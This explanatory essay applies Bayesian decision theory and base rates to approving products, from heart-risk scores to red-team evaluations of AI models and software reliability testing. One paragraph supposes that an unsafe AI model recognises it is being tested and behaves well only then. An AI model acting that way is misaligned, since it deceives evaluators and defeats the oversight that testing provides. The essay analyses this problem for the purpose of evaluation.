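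At the 20% threshold, Collins and Altman concluded that the Framingham score had no clinical benefit for either sex. Van Calster and Vickers interpreted the same results as showing that the score was harmful at thresholds of about 20% and above. Harm is consistent with their simulations, since the score overstated risks and the threshold was well above the actual ten-year risk, which was 8.7% for men and 6.6% for women. QRISK2 found five more cases per 1,000 men than Framingham without increasing unnecessary treatment.

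The regret per patient was small, but the total loss was important because the error affected so many men in the same direction. A threshold of 20% implies that failing to treat a man who will have a heart attack is four times as bad as treating a man who won't, so the multiplier in the regret formula is 5. Treating a man whose actual risk is 15% because his score is 20% has a regret of 5 × 5%, or a quarter of the harm of one unnecessary treatment.

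Such a correction would have helped less for women. Their actual risk rose with age along a curve, while their predicted risk rose along a straight line. Women of different ages with the same score therefore probably had different actual risks, and no adjustment to the score alone could have separated them. The data were also incomplete. Cholesterol measurements were missing for about 78% of patients, so Collins and Altman filled them in statistically, and only 14% of patients had a full ten years of follow-up.

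NICE withdrew its recommendation of the Framingham equation in 2010. *Impact of lowering the risk threshold for statin treatment on statin prescribing* reports that NICE lowered the threshold for statins from 20% to 10% in July 2014, which by NICE's estimate made another 4.5 million people eligible. *Age and sex specific thresholds for risk stratification of cardiovascular disease* reports that NICE's 2023 guideline recommends the latest version of QRISK, although many clinical computer systems still used the previous version. Lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% raises the implied loss ratio from 4 to 9. If doctors had used the 10% threshold with a score that still overstated men's risk by five percentage points, they would have treated men from an actual risk of about 5%, as if the ratio were 19.

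## Base rates and how they move the decision

A stated probability usually combines the base rate, which is how common unsafe cases are among candidates of the same kind, with the test results for the candidate itself. A test result can't settle the decision alone, because the same result can justify approval at one base rate and refusal at another.

### Bayes' rule as a demand on evidence

Bayes' rule is simplest in odds. If the probability of being unsafe is 10%, the odds are 1 to 9, or 0.11. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result for an unsafe candidate, divided by its probability for a safe one. Then

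odds after the test = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the prior odds come from the base rate. A result with a likelihood ratio below 1 lowers the odds that the candidate is unsafe, and a result with a ratio above 1 raises them.

The approval rule approves when the odds after the test are below 1/L. Dividing both sides by the prior odds turns this into a demand on the evidence: approve when

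likelihood ratio < 1 / (L × prior odds).

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives this condition for tests in which people try to make an AI model produce harmful outputs. In her example, a regulator considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts from even odds, so the regulator needs a likelihood ratio of 1/100 or less to approve. If the same regulator started from a base rate of 1%, a ratio of 0.99 would be enough, so almost any reassuring result would justify approval. If either the loss ratio or the prior odds increase tenfold, the evidence must be ten times as strong.

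Suppose that 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe models pass a test. The likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe is 0.20/0.95, or 0.21, for a pass and 0.80/0.05, or 16, for a fail. With L = 99, the approval threshold is a 1% probability that the model is unsafe.

| Base rate | Risk after a pass | Decision | Risk after a fail | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | 0.01% | approve | 0.8% | approve |
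| 1% | 0.2% | approve | 14% | refuse |
| 10% | 2.3% | refuse | 64% | refuse |

The test affects the decision only if the base rate is between about 0.06% and 4.6%. Below that range the rule approves even the models that fail, and above it the rule refuses even the models that pass, so in either case the agency could skip the test.

### The break-even base rate

The upper end of the range, 4.6%, is the break-even base rate for a pass. At that base rate, approving and refusing a model that has passed have the same expected loss. Solving the condition above for the base rate gives

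break-even base rate = 1 / (1 + L × likelihood ratio).

An agency could announce that a model passed its test and has a 0.2% probability of being unsafe. This figure depends on the assumed base rate of 1%, which readers can't see. The agency could instead announce that the model passed, and that approving it is the better decision if fewer than 4.6% of comparable models are unsafe. This second statement doesn't assume how common unsafe models are, so someone who believes the base rate is 1% and someone who believes it is 10% can both accept it and see that their disagreement isn't about the test.

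The break-even rate still depends on the loss ratio. For the same test, it is 20% if L is 19 and about 0.5% if L is 999. It also depends on the two pass rates, and the rate for unsafe models is hard to measure because testers need models they already know to be unsafe. If 40% of unsafe models pass instead of 20%, the break-even rate falls to 2.3%. If only 5% pass, it rises to 16%. Kaur proposes a reporting template that lists the likelihood ratio, the loss ratio and the prior odds separately, so readers can calculate the break-even rate and substitute their own assumptions.

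### Base-rate neglect

Most people find it hard to weigh base rates properly. *Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry* describes a well-known problem in which a woman has a 1% risk of breast cancer before a mammogram, and the mammogram comes back positive. The test detects 79.2% of cancers and correctly clears 90.4% of healthy women. Her probability of cancer is now 7.7%, because false positives from the much larger healthy group outnumber the few true positives. When David Eddy informally surveyed about 100 physicians, most put the probability at about 75%.

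More recent studies have found the same error among specialists. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* (2026) found varying degrees of base-rate neglect in many surgeons' answers. In one of its examples, a positive scan raises a patient's chance of a fracture in the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, from 5% to only about 15%. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* found that radiologists gave too little weight to the base rate and too much to the individual case when interpreting the output of software that marks suspicious areas on scans.

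One explanation is that people judge how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another when they were asked how probable the hypothesis is given the result. *Empirical Bayes Methods, Evidentialism, and the Inferential Roles They Play* distinguishes between the two. A positive result on a good test can be strong evidence of a rare disease and still leave the disease improbable. The approval rule requires the probability of the hypothesis, but the likelihood ratio measures only the strength of the evidence.

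Base-rate neglect can lead an official to refuse an acceptable model or approve one that is too risky. Suppose she hears that 20% of unsafe models pass a test and concludes that a model which passes has a 20% chance of being unsafe. If only 1% of the candidates are unsafe, she refuses a model whose actual risk is 0.2%, and her regret is 0.8 units. Suppose instead that only 0.5% of unsafe models pass a stricter test, while 95% of safe models still do. She puts the risk at 0.5% and approves. If 80% of the candidates are unsafe, the actual risk after a pass is 2.1%, and her regret is 1.1 units.

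### When a valid test does worse than the base rate

The classic paper on base rates in testing is Meehl and Rosen's (1955) *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. Clinical psychologists were using questionnaires and scoring scales to classify patients. A test is valid if its results really differ between the groups it is supposed to separate, but Meehl and Rosen argued that a useful test must also lead to more correct decisions than using the base rates alone. They complained that this was difficult or impossible to check for most tests, partly because base rates were "virtually never reported".

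The test in the example above is valid, since safe models pass far more often than unsafe ones. But if 1% of models are unsafe, decisions based on the test are correct 94.9% of the time, while approving every model would be correct 99% of the time. By Meehl and Rosen's standard, the agency should drop the test.

That standard counts both kinds of error equally. The table instead gives the total loss for 1,000 candidates under the 99-to-1 rule.

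| Base rate | Approve all | Refuse all | Approve if the model passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | 49.5 | 999.5 | 59.9 |
| 1% | 990 | 990 | 247.5 |
| 10% | 9,900 | 900 | 2,025 |

At a base rate of 1%, the test is well worth using even though it lowers the number of correct decisions. Meehl and Rosen's warning still applies at the other two base rates. When 10% of models are unsafe, approving those that pass leads to more than twice the loss of refusing every model, because 20 of the 875 models that pass are unsafe and each adds 99 units of loss.

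The approval rule avoids this loss if it uses the right base rate, because it then refuses even the models that pass. If the agency assumes a base rate of 1% when the true rate is 10%, it will approve those models, and its regret will be 1,125 units per 1,000 candidates, even if its test data are perfectly accurate.

### Correcting for a changed base rate

A forecasting model's probabilities reflect the base rate of its training cases. Medical researchers often recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people, because a random sample would contain too few sick ones. A model fitted to such data gives probabilities that are right for a population in which half the people are sick. It will greatly overstate the risk when used on the general public.

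If the new base rate is known, the correction is simple. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive it from Bayes' rule and describe it as well known. For two classes, it can be written as

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds).

Suppose an agency fits a model to equal numbers of safe and unsafe candidates, and the model gives a new candidate a 10% probability of being unsafe. If the real base rate is 1%, the model's odds of 1/9 must be multiplied by 1/99. The corrected probability is about 0.11%, which changes the decision from refusal to approval. This correction is a logistic recalibration that changes only the intercept *a*, so the ranking of candidates stays the same.

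The formula assumes that the distribution of evidence within each class stays the same. If 20% of unsafe candidates passed a test in the old population, 20% must pass it in the new one, and the pass rate for safe candidates must also stay the same. Only the proportions of safe and unsafe candidates may change. Saerens and colleagues consider this assumption natural when researchers choose the training cases purely by outcome, as in the study with equal numbers of sick and healthy people. It is much less secure when the new population differs because time has passed or the technology has changed.

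### Estimating the new base rate without outcomes

Often nobody knows the new base rate. The standard method estimates it from the test results of the new candidates, without finding out which ones are unsafe. If b is the base rate in the example, the share of candidates that pass is 0.95(1 − b) + 0.20b. An agency that sees 87.5% of a large batch pass can solve for b and get 10%. But this estimate is sensitive to the assumed pass rates. If 92% of safe models pass instead of 95%, the same result implies a base rate of about 6%, and if 88% pass, it implies less than 1%.

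Saerens and colleagues estimate the base rate from each candidate's stated probability instead of only from whether it passed or failed. Their method starts with the training base rate, corrects every probability with the formula above, and takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the new estimate. It then repeats the correction and averaging with the latest estimate until it stops changing. This is an instance of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, a general method for estimating quantities when some of the data are missing (here, the true classes of the new cases).

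The researchers tested both methods on artificial data. They trained a neural network on 500 cases from each of two classes, then applied it to sets of 1,000 cases in which the share of the first class ranged from 10% to 90%. When the true share was 10%, the EM method's average estimate was 14.7% and the standard method's was 18.1%. Correcting the probabilities with the EM estimate raised the share of correct classifications from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% with the true base rate. They also ran a statistical test for whether the base rate had changed. It detected the change in all ten runs at every altered base rate and gave no false alarms when the rate was still 50%.

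These results are encouraging for problems with large batches and common outcomes, but an approval agency may have only a handful of candidates and a base rate near 1%, far below the lowest rate in the experiment. When the true base rate was very high or very low, both methods also gave estimates too close to the training base rate of 50%. An estimate 1.5 times the true rate hardly affects the number of correct classifications, but it could easily change the decision under the 99-to-1 rule.

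Both methods also assume that behaviour within each class stays fixed. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* warns that such corrections may fail when it changes, and proposes dividing each class into subclasses whose proportions can vary. Suppose unsafe models come in two types, and the test passes 10% of the first type and 60% of the second. If four-fifths of unsafe models are of the first type, 20% of all unsafe models pass. If the proportions are reversed in the next generation, 50% pass, although neither type has changed. The break-even base rate then falls from 4.6% to 1.9%. An agency that corrected only for the total number of unsafe models would miss this.

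### The Kawasaki model at two hospitals

For the model for children with Kawasaki disease, the developers changed the training set's base rate on purpose. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* reports that 39 of the 1,635 children in the training set (2.39%) had the serious coronary aneurysms that the model was meant to predict. The developers oversampled these cases until they made up 49.05% of the set. Among the children held back for validation, the model then predicted about 300 cases when there were 16, an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.054.

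To go from a base rate of 49.05% back to 2.39%, the correction formula divides the odds by about 39, so a prediction of 50% becomes about 2.5%. The developers instead fitted the intercept, the a of logistic recalibration, to the outcomes of the validation children. The resulting ratio of 1.00 between predicted and observed totals is weak evidence that the corrected model works, because fitting the intercept to a group of patients makes the two totals match in that group.

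The developers then tried the model at a second hospital, in Fuzhou, where 43 of 443 children (9.7%) had serious aneurysms, compared with a base rate of 2.4% at the first hospital, in Suzhou. The original model still predicted too many cases, with an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.21. Fitting a new intercept to the Fuzhou patients again brought the ratio to 1.00.

The prior odds in Fuzhou were about 4.5 times those in Suzhou, so doctors in Fuzhou who used the Suzhou intercept would have understated the odds by roughly that factor. A child with a stated risk of 3% would have had an actual risk of about 12%, assuming the symptoms and blood results had the same distribution within each class in both cities. There is some doubt about that assumption, because a change in the base rate alone would not have changed the calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are neither too extreme nor too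 moderate. The slope in Fuzhou was 0.72, though its confidence interval was wide enough to include 1.

The researchers could not explain the difference between the hospitals. They mentioned genetic background and how quickly doctors recognise the disease as possible reasons, but lacked the data to investigate. A doctor at a third hospital would therefore not know whether to start from 2.4%, 9.7% or some other figure, even though the disease is the same and both hospitals followed the same diagnostic criteria.

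### Which earlier cases count

The doctor faces the reference-class problem. Every case belongs to many groups, and the frequency of the outcome differs among them. John Venn discussed the problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

*Is the replication crisis a base-rate fallacy?* observes that people usually accept a prior probability for a disease when there are data on how common it is in the population. A new kind of product has no such data, so the agency has to decide which older products resemble it.

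Suppose a developer submits an AI model that can operate laboratory equipment. The following invented counts illustrate how much the choice of reference class can matter.

| Earlier cases counted | Unsafe | Base rate | Risk after a pass | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All language models released in five years | 4 of 2,000 | 0.2% | 0.04% | approve |
| Models among the most capable at release | 3 of 60 | 5% | 1.1% | refuse |
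| Models able to operate laboratory equipment | 1 of 3 | 33% | 9.5% | refuse |

The new model belongs to all three classes, but their base rates differ by a factor of more than 150. Reichenbach's advice is of limited help here. The narrowest class is the most relevant, but it has only three models, one of them unsafe, so a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 91%. The broadest class has plenty of data, but most of it is about models that could never have done much harm. The agency can also narrow the class in other ways, such as by developer or training method, and each would give a different base rate.

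The base rate also depends on the definition of "unsafe". Counting only incidents with many victims gives a lower rate than counting every serious incident, and following products for ten years finds more failures than following them for one. Some failures are never discovered. If three such choices can each change the estimate fivefold, the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 125.

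Kaur describes the base rates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms from AI as "contested and largely unmeasured". She is writing about how often models produce harmful outputs. The share of models that are unsafe depends on those rates, so it is at least as hard to estimate.

An agency can also accidentally count the same evidence twice. Suppose 10% of all submitted models are unsafe, and developers release only those that pass the test in the earlier example. Then 2.3% of released models are unsafe. If the agency takes 2.3% as its base rate and multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio for passing that same test, it gets 0.5% and approves. The correct figure is still 2.3%, because every released model has already passed the test.

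### Using a rough base rate

The main argument for using a rough base rate is that an agency can't decide without one. An agency that approves every model that passes the test, without stating a base rate, is still acting as if fewer than 4.6% of models were unsafe. Stating the rate at least lets other people dispute it.

A rough figure may also be good enough. If the plausible reference classes give base rates from 0.1% to 3%, all of them are below 4.6% and lead to the same decision after a pass, even though they differ thirtyfold. In the neural network experiment by Saerens and colleagues, an estimate of 14.7% in place of 10% recovered most of the lost accuracy. The alternative to a rough base rate is often unaided judgment, which has its own errors. *Clinical Reasoning*, a review of psychological assessment, reports the argument that psychologists decide more accurately with base rates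 than with clinical judgment, and that ignoring base rates does the most damage when they conflict with other information about the patient.

A rough base rate can look like a measurement once it is in the formula. In the laboratory example, the choice of reference class in effect determines the decision. A developer could defend a base rate of 0.2% and a critic one of 33%, both with accurate counts. Averaging the two would hide the fact that the decision depends on this choice. An agency can avoid this by carrying a range of base rates through the calculation, but the range will sometimes include the break-even rate.

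Existing figures may also describe the wrong cases. *Clinical Reasoning* notes that published base rates often cover a whole population, whereas in many clinics almost every client has a problem of some kind. Similarly, a failure rate for ordinary software would be a poor guide to a product that developers submitted for review because it was unusually powerful.

An optimistic base rate is especially dangerous because it can lead the agency to disregard a failed test. At a base rate of 0.05%, the rule approves a model that fails the test, even though failing multiplies its odds of being unsafe by 16. Approval is correct if the 0.05% comes from thousands of comparable cases. If it is a guess about a new technology, the failed test is probably better treated as evidence that the guess was wrong.

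Better tests can reduce the importance of the base rate. Someone who starts from a base rate of one unsafe model in three needs a likelihood ratio below about 0.02 to approve a model under the 99-to-1 rule. If 95% of safe models pass the test, fewer than 2% of unsafe models must pass it.

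## What a clean test record can show

When the base rate of unsafe candidates is high, an agency can approve a candidate only if an unsafe one would almost certainly have failed the tests. The agency's evidence is often a clean record, meaning a series of tests with no failures. Its strength depends on the number of tests and how often an unsafe candidate would fail them.

### The rule of three

Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to a proportion p of requests, and each answer is independent of the others. The probability of n harmless answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find an upper bound on p, we look for the rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

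(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three: after n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Three hundred clean trials give a bound of 1%, and 3,000 give 0.1%.

Kaur applies the rule to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts designed to draw harmful answers from a model. If a model gives no harmful answers, the exact bound is 0.57%, or one in 174. The largest of the eight test sets she reviews has 2,100 questions, which lowers the bound to 0.14%.

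The bound means a model with a rate above 0.57% would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record. It doesn't mean the model has a 95% chance of being below 0.57%, because that also depends on the base rate. The bound is fairly weak, since a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would have a 59% chance of giving none in all 520.

### The likelihood ratio of a clean record

The approval rule needs a likelihood ratio, which requires two harm rates to compare. Let u be the rate of a dangerous model and s the rate of an acceptable one. After n clean trials,

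likelihood ratio = [(1 − u)/(1 − s)]^n ≈ e^(−n(u − s)).

The rule approves when this ratio is below 1/(L × prior odds), so the number of clean trials it needs is approximately

n = ln(L × prior odds) / (u − s).

In Kaur's example, the regulator has L = 100 and even prior odds, so it needs a ratio of 1/100 or less. In the table below, the acceptable rate is half the dangerous rate.

| Dangerous rate | Acceptable rate | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean trials | Risk, starting from 50% | Clean trials needed for approval |
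| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 0.073 | 6.8% | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.77 | 44% | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.97 | 49% | 92,097 |

A clean run on AdvBench is good evidence against a harm rate of 1 in 100 but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000, because a model that fails so rarely would probably produce a clean run anyway.

The required number of trials rises only with the logarithm of the loss ratio, L. Increasing L from 100 to 1,000 raises the first figure from 915 to 1,372, while making the dangerous rate ten times lower instead raises it to 9,204. So people may want similar amounts of testing even if they disagree about how bad a false approval would be, but not if they disagree about what harm rate is dangerous.

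The number of clean trials needed depends just as much on the gap between the acceptable and dangerous rates of harmful answers. If the acceptable model never gave a harmful answer, 459 clean trials would be enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 100. If its rate were nine-tenths of the dangerous rate, approval would take about 4,560 clean trials.

An agency that insisted on a clean record would also refuse nearly every acceptable model. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 200 has only a 1% chance of completing 915 trials without a harmful answer. The likelihood ratio is still 1/100, because a model with a rate of 1 in 100 has only a 0.01% chance. A more practical rule would tolerate some failures. Each harmful answer doubles the odds that the model is the dangerous one, and another 138 clean trials offset it. Under this rule, an acceptable model would need about 3,000 trials on average to reach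 the same ratio, and would give about 15 harmful answers.

Kaur works at APIsec, a security company. She acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that she has assumed the harm rates, since developers have published few estimates. She concludes that existing test sets are large enough for common harms and far too small for rare ones. That conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumed rates, but the exact trial counts do.

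Besides running more prompts, evaluators can get stronger evidence by having an expert try to break the model, adjusting each attempt to the previous answers. Such a campaign may succeed against most dangerous models. In Kaur's illustration, it succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, and three independent failed campaigns have a combined ratio of 1/729. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure has a likelihood ratio of only 2/3. A high success rate against dangerous models therefore isn't enough to make a failed campaign strong evidence.

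The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on earlier ones. Again, measuring its success rate against dangerous models requires models already known to be dangerous. Kaur finds that almost no developer reports such a result.

### When the count overstates the evidence

The formulas assume independent trials, but test designers often write many prompts from one template. A model that refuses the first version of a request will probably refuse the other nine as well. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect,

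design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. The result is the effective sample size. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones. The upper bound on the harm rate rises from 0.57% to about 1.9%.

This correction is approximate, as Kaur notes, and it may be too severe for clean records. The beta-binomial distribution, which models the correlation directly, gives a bound of about 1.2% in the same example. Both methods show that the simple count makes the record look better than it is.

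Repeated answers to one prompt cause the same problem. Kaur's example is a report by the AI company Anthropic on its Claude 2 model, in which four of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so four in 328 is the share of prompts that produced such a response at least once. For one of the four prompts, about half of the responses were more harmful than the refusal. Users receive one response at a time, so their risk depends on how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, which the published figures don't show.

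Even a large number of independent test prompts can give a misleading result if they differ from real requests. Suppose 2% of real requests are in a language that the test set leaves out, and the model answers half of those harmfully. Its harm rate in use is at least 1%, but it could pass a million tests in the other languages. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. By two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. This is only weak evidence against the test sets, because their designers meant to imitate attackers, and Kaur had no large collection of real attacks to compare them with.

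A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. More testing of the same kind then stops helping. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of recognising the test and avoiding every harmful answer, at least 10% of unsafe models will have clean records after any number of trials. Even if safe models always pass, the likelihood ratio can't fall below 0.1, so a 50% prior risk can't fall below 9%. With L = 100 and even prior odds, no clean record would justify approval unless that 10% chance were instead below 1%. Testing known dangerous models may not reveal the problem, because those models might not recognise the test even if the new one does.

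### A Bayesian rule for landing controllers

Jiang and Yang (2026), *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, give a rule for deciding directly from a test record whether to approve a controller, a program that has learned to land a simulated aircraft. A landing is safe if the position, speed and angle at touchdown are within set limits and both landing legs touch the ground. A controller is good enough if it lands safely at least 95% of the time.

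Jiang and Yang start by treating every success rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely, and update the probabilities after each simulated landing. They run at least 30 landings and at most 100, approving the controller once the probability that it is good enough reaches 95% and rejecting it if this probability falls to 5%.

Of the 12 controllers tested, the rule rejected nine after 30 to 32 landings, approved one, and left two undecided after 100. One of the undecided controllers had landed safely 95.7% of the time. A rule based only on this success rate would have approved it, but there was only a 57% probability that its true rate was at least 95%.

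A fixed confidence requirement is equivalent to a loss ratio. Approving at 95% confidence means accepting a 5% probability that the controller is inadequate, so t is 5%. Since t = 1/(1 + L), L is 19. Jiang and Yang leave the loss from rejecting a good controller to future work, but their rule implies that the loss from approving a bad one is 19 times as large. Requiring 95% confidence for both a toy drone and an airliner assigns them the same loss ratio.

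With this prior, a loss ratio L of 19 and a required success rate of 95%, a controller that never fails is approved after 58 landings. It would need 89 landings if L were 99, or 2,994 if L stayed at 19 but the required success rate were 99.9%. The prior is also less neutral than it looks, because treating every success rate as equally likely implies a 95% probability, before any testing, that the controller is below the 95% standard.

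The experiment is a demonstration in a simplified simulator, and Jiang and Yang did not measure how often their rule approves inadequate controllers. Their report that the approved controller passed at landing 74 is also puzzling, because under the stated settings approval should come at landing 58 with no failures or landing 92 with one.

Checking the results after every test can increase false approvals, especially if the prior is wrong. Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, study AI systems that keep revising an answer until an automatic evaluator accepts it. If a bad answer has a 1% chance of being accepted at each independent attempt, it has a 63% chance of being accepted within 100 attempts. They propose a running score that starts at 1 and isn't expected to rise at any step if the system can't solve the task. The system releases an answer only when the score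 reaches 1/α, for example 20 if α is 5%. On a task the system can't solve, the probability that the score ever gets that high is at most α, however often anyone checks.

### The limits of reliability testing

Long before chatbots existed, aviation authorities required critical systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

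Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test whether a system meets a similar standard, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this standard fails on average once every ten billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once. By the rule of three, they would need to test for three times as long without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the system meets the standard.

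Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could find and fix faults, then extrapolate from the improvement. The first faults in a program usually cause frequent failures, so programmers find them quickly. The remaining faults appear less and less often. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to data from an experimental program and found that the program would meet the standard after 23 repairs, but that just finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

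Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so tests passed before the repair are weaker evidence about the repaired version.

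Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives one input a month in use, but engineers can test it on a new input every tenth of a second, it would need only 16 days of testing. They doubt this helps much in practice, because systems that act rarely usually take longer to process each input. Developers can also test chatbots quickly by sending prompts in parallel. But 92,097 clean trials would be useful only if the prompts were varied enough to count as independent and someone could reliably judge every answer.

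Engineers still use statistical testing for critical software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends it at the strictest level, while recognising that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Tests are rarely the only evidence. Engineers may have inspected the code or proved parts of it correct, and a Bayesian can include this evidence in the prior. But few people can honestly give a complete probability distribution for a failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the parts of the prior they can defend, and the method fills in the rest to make the conclusion as pessimistic as possible.

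For example, an assessor might believe there is a 50% chance that a program has no faults, and be unwilling to say anything more. Let b be the highest tolerable failure rate. The worst assumption about the other 50% is that the failure rate is barely above b, since a program like that has the best chance of passing while still being unacceptable. After n clean tests, the probability that the rate exceeds b is at most

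(1 − b)^n / [1 + (1 − b)^n].

If b is 1 in 1,000, this limit falls to 1% after 4,593 clean tests. The assessor can then approve under the 99-to-1 rule without justifying a full prior.

The method also shows when a belief is too vague for tests to help. Another assessor might say only that she is 90% confident the failure rate is below b. The worst case consistent with her belief puts the good programs just below b and the bad ones just above it. Both kinds pass equally often, so the risk that the failure rate is above b stays at 10% after any number of clean tests.

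*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) examines more detailed partial beliefs. If these beliefs include some chance that the software has no faults, the guaranteed probability that a further run will not fail approaches 1 as clean tests accumulate.

Conservative inference doesn't remove the limits that Butler and Finelli described. If an assessor starts with a 50% probability that a program has no faults, it still takes 4.6 billion failure-free hours to reduce to 1% the risk that its failure rate is above one in a billion hours. Only strong evidence of another kind, such as a proof, can reduce the hours needed. It is hard to see what would justify a 50% probability of no faults for a language model that answers almost any request.

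Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, extend the method to doubts about the tests themselves. Their example takes its target of one failure in 10,000 demands from the assessment of a protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power plant in Britain. The assessor allows a 5% chance that test results are positively correlated, which could happen if all the tests were too easy or if the checking program missed failures. If she assumed independence, her confidence would rise towards certainty as clean tests accumulated. With the 5% doubt, her conservative confidence rises at first but then falls towards zero.

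A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose a good program fails once in 20,000 demands, a bad one fails once in 5,000, and there is a 5% chance that the tests can't detect the bad program's failures.

| Clean tests | Chance of this record, good program | Chance of this record, bad program | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 37% | 6.7% | 0.18 |
| 60,000 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.7% | 5.0% | 7.4 |

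After 100,000 clean tests, the record is evidence that the program is bad. Even a good program should have failed at least once by then, so the better explanation is now that the tests can't detect failures.

The reversal occurs only if the good program has a failure rate above zero and the tests are more likely to miss failures in a bad program than in a good one. Salako and Zhao report that, in preliminary results, the gap between conservative and ordinary confidence is much smaller if the assessor allows some chance of no faults. A very long clean record is therefore most worrying when the assessor rules out a fault-free system. The best next step then is probably to plant some known failures and see whether the tests find them.

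### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Blind tests are one example of a wider problem. Any calculated risk assumes that the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, include the chance that it is not:

total risk = (risk if sound × probability sound) + (risk if flawed × probability flawed).

Suppose a safety argument puts the risk of disaster at one in a million, has a 1% chance of being flawed, and would leave a 2% risk if it were. The total is

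0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0002,

or about one in 5,000. Almost all of this comes from the second term, so improving the original estimate to one in a billion would barely change the total. The chance of a flaw puts a floor under the risk.

The floor affects the decision only if it is above the approval threshold. With L = 99, the threshold is 1%, and one in 5,000 is far below it. With L = 9,999, the threshold is one in 10,000, so the rule would approve based on the stated estimate but refuse based on the total.

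Ord and colleagues use retractions of scientific papers as evidence of how often arguments are flawed. One statistical estimate is that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the underlying theory, in the model of the particular case, and in the calculations. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb's yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

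Their main case is particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists considered whether it could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

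The safety case had a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth and Moon having survived natural collisions of the same kind. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, which was even lower than the original estimate.

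The example also shows that the hardest number to defend is the risk if the argument is flawed. This is the risk someone would assign without the argument, so it is similar to a base rate. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues calculate that keeping expected deaths below 1,000 would require this risk to be under 0.15%, assuming a one in 10,000 chance of a flaw. They consider that figure too low to accept without a further argument, but someone who thinks physics experiments almost never threaten the planet would accept it easily.

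Uncertainty could also lower a risk estimate, but when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same point about courts, after a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster at the Geneva collider. With a number that small, a mistake in the derivation is far more likely to matter than the number itself.

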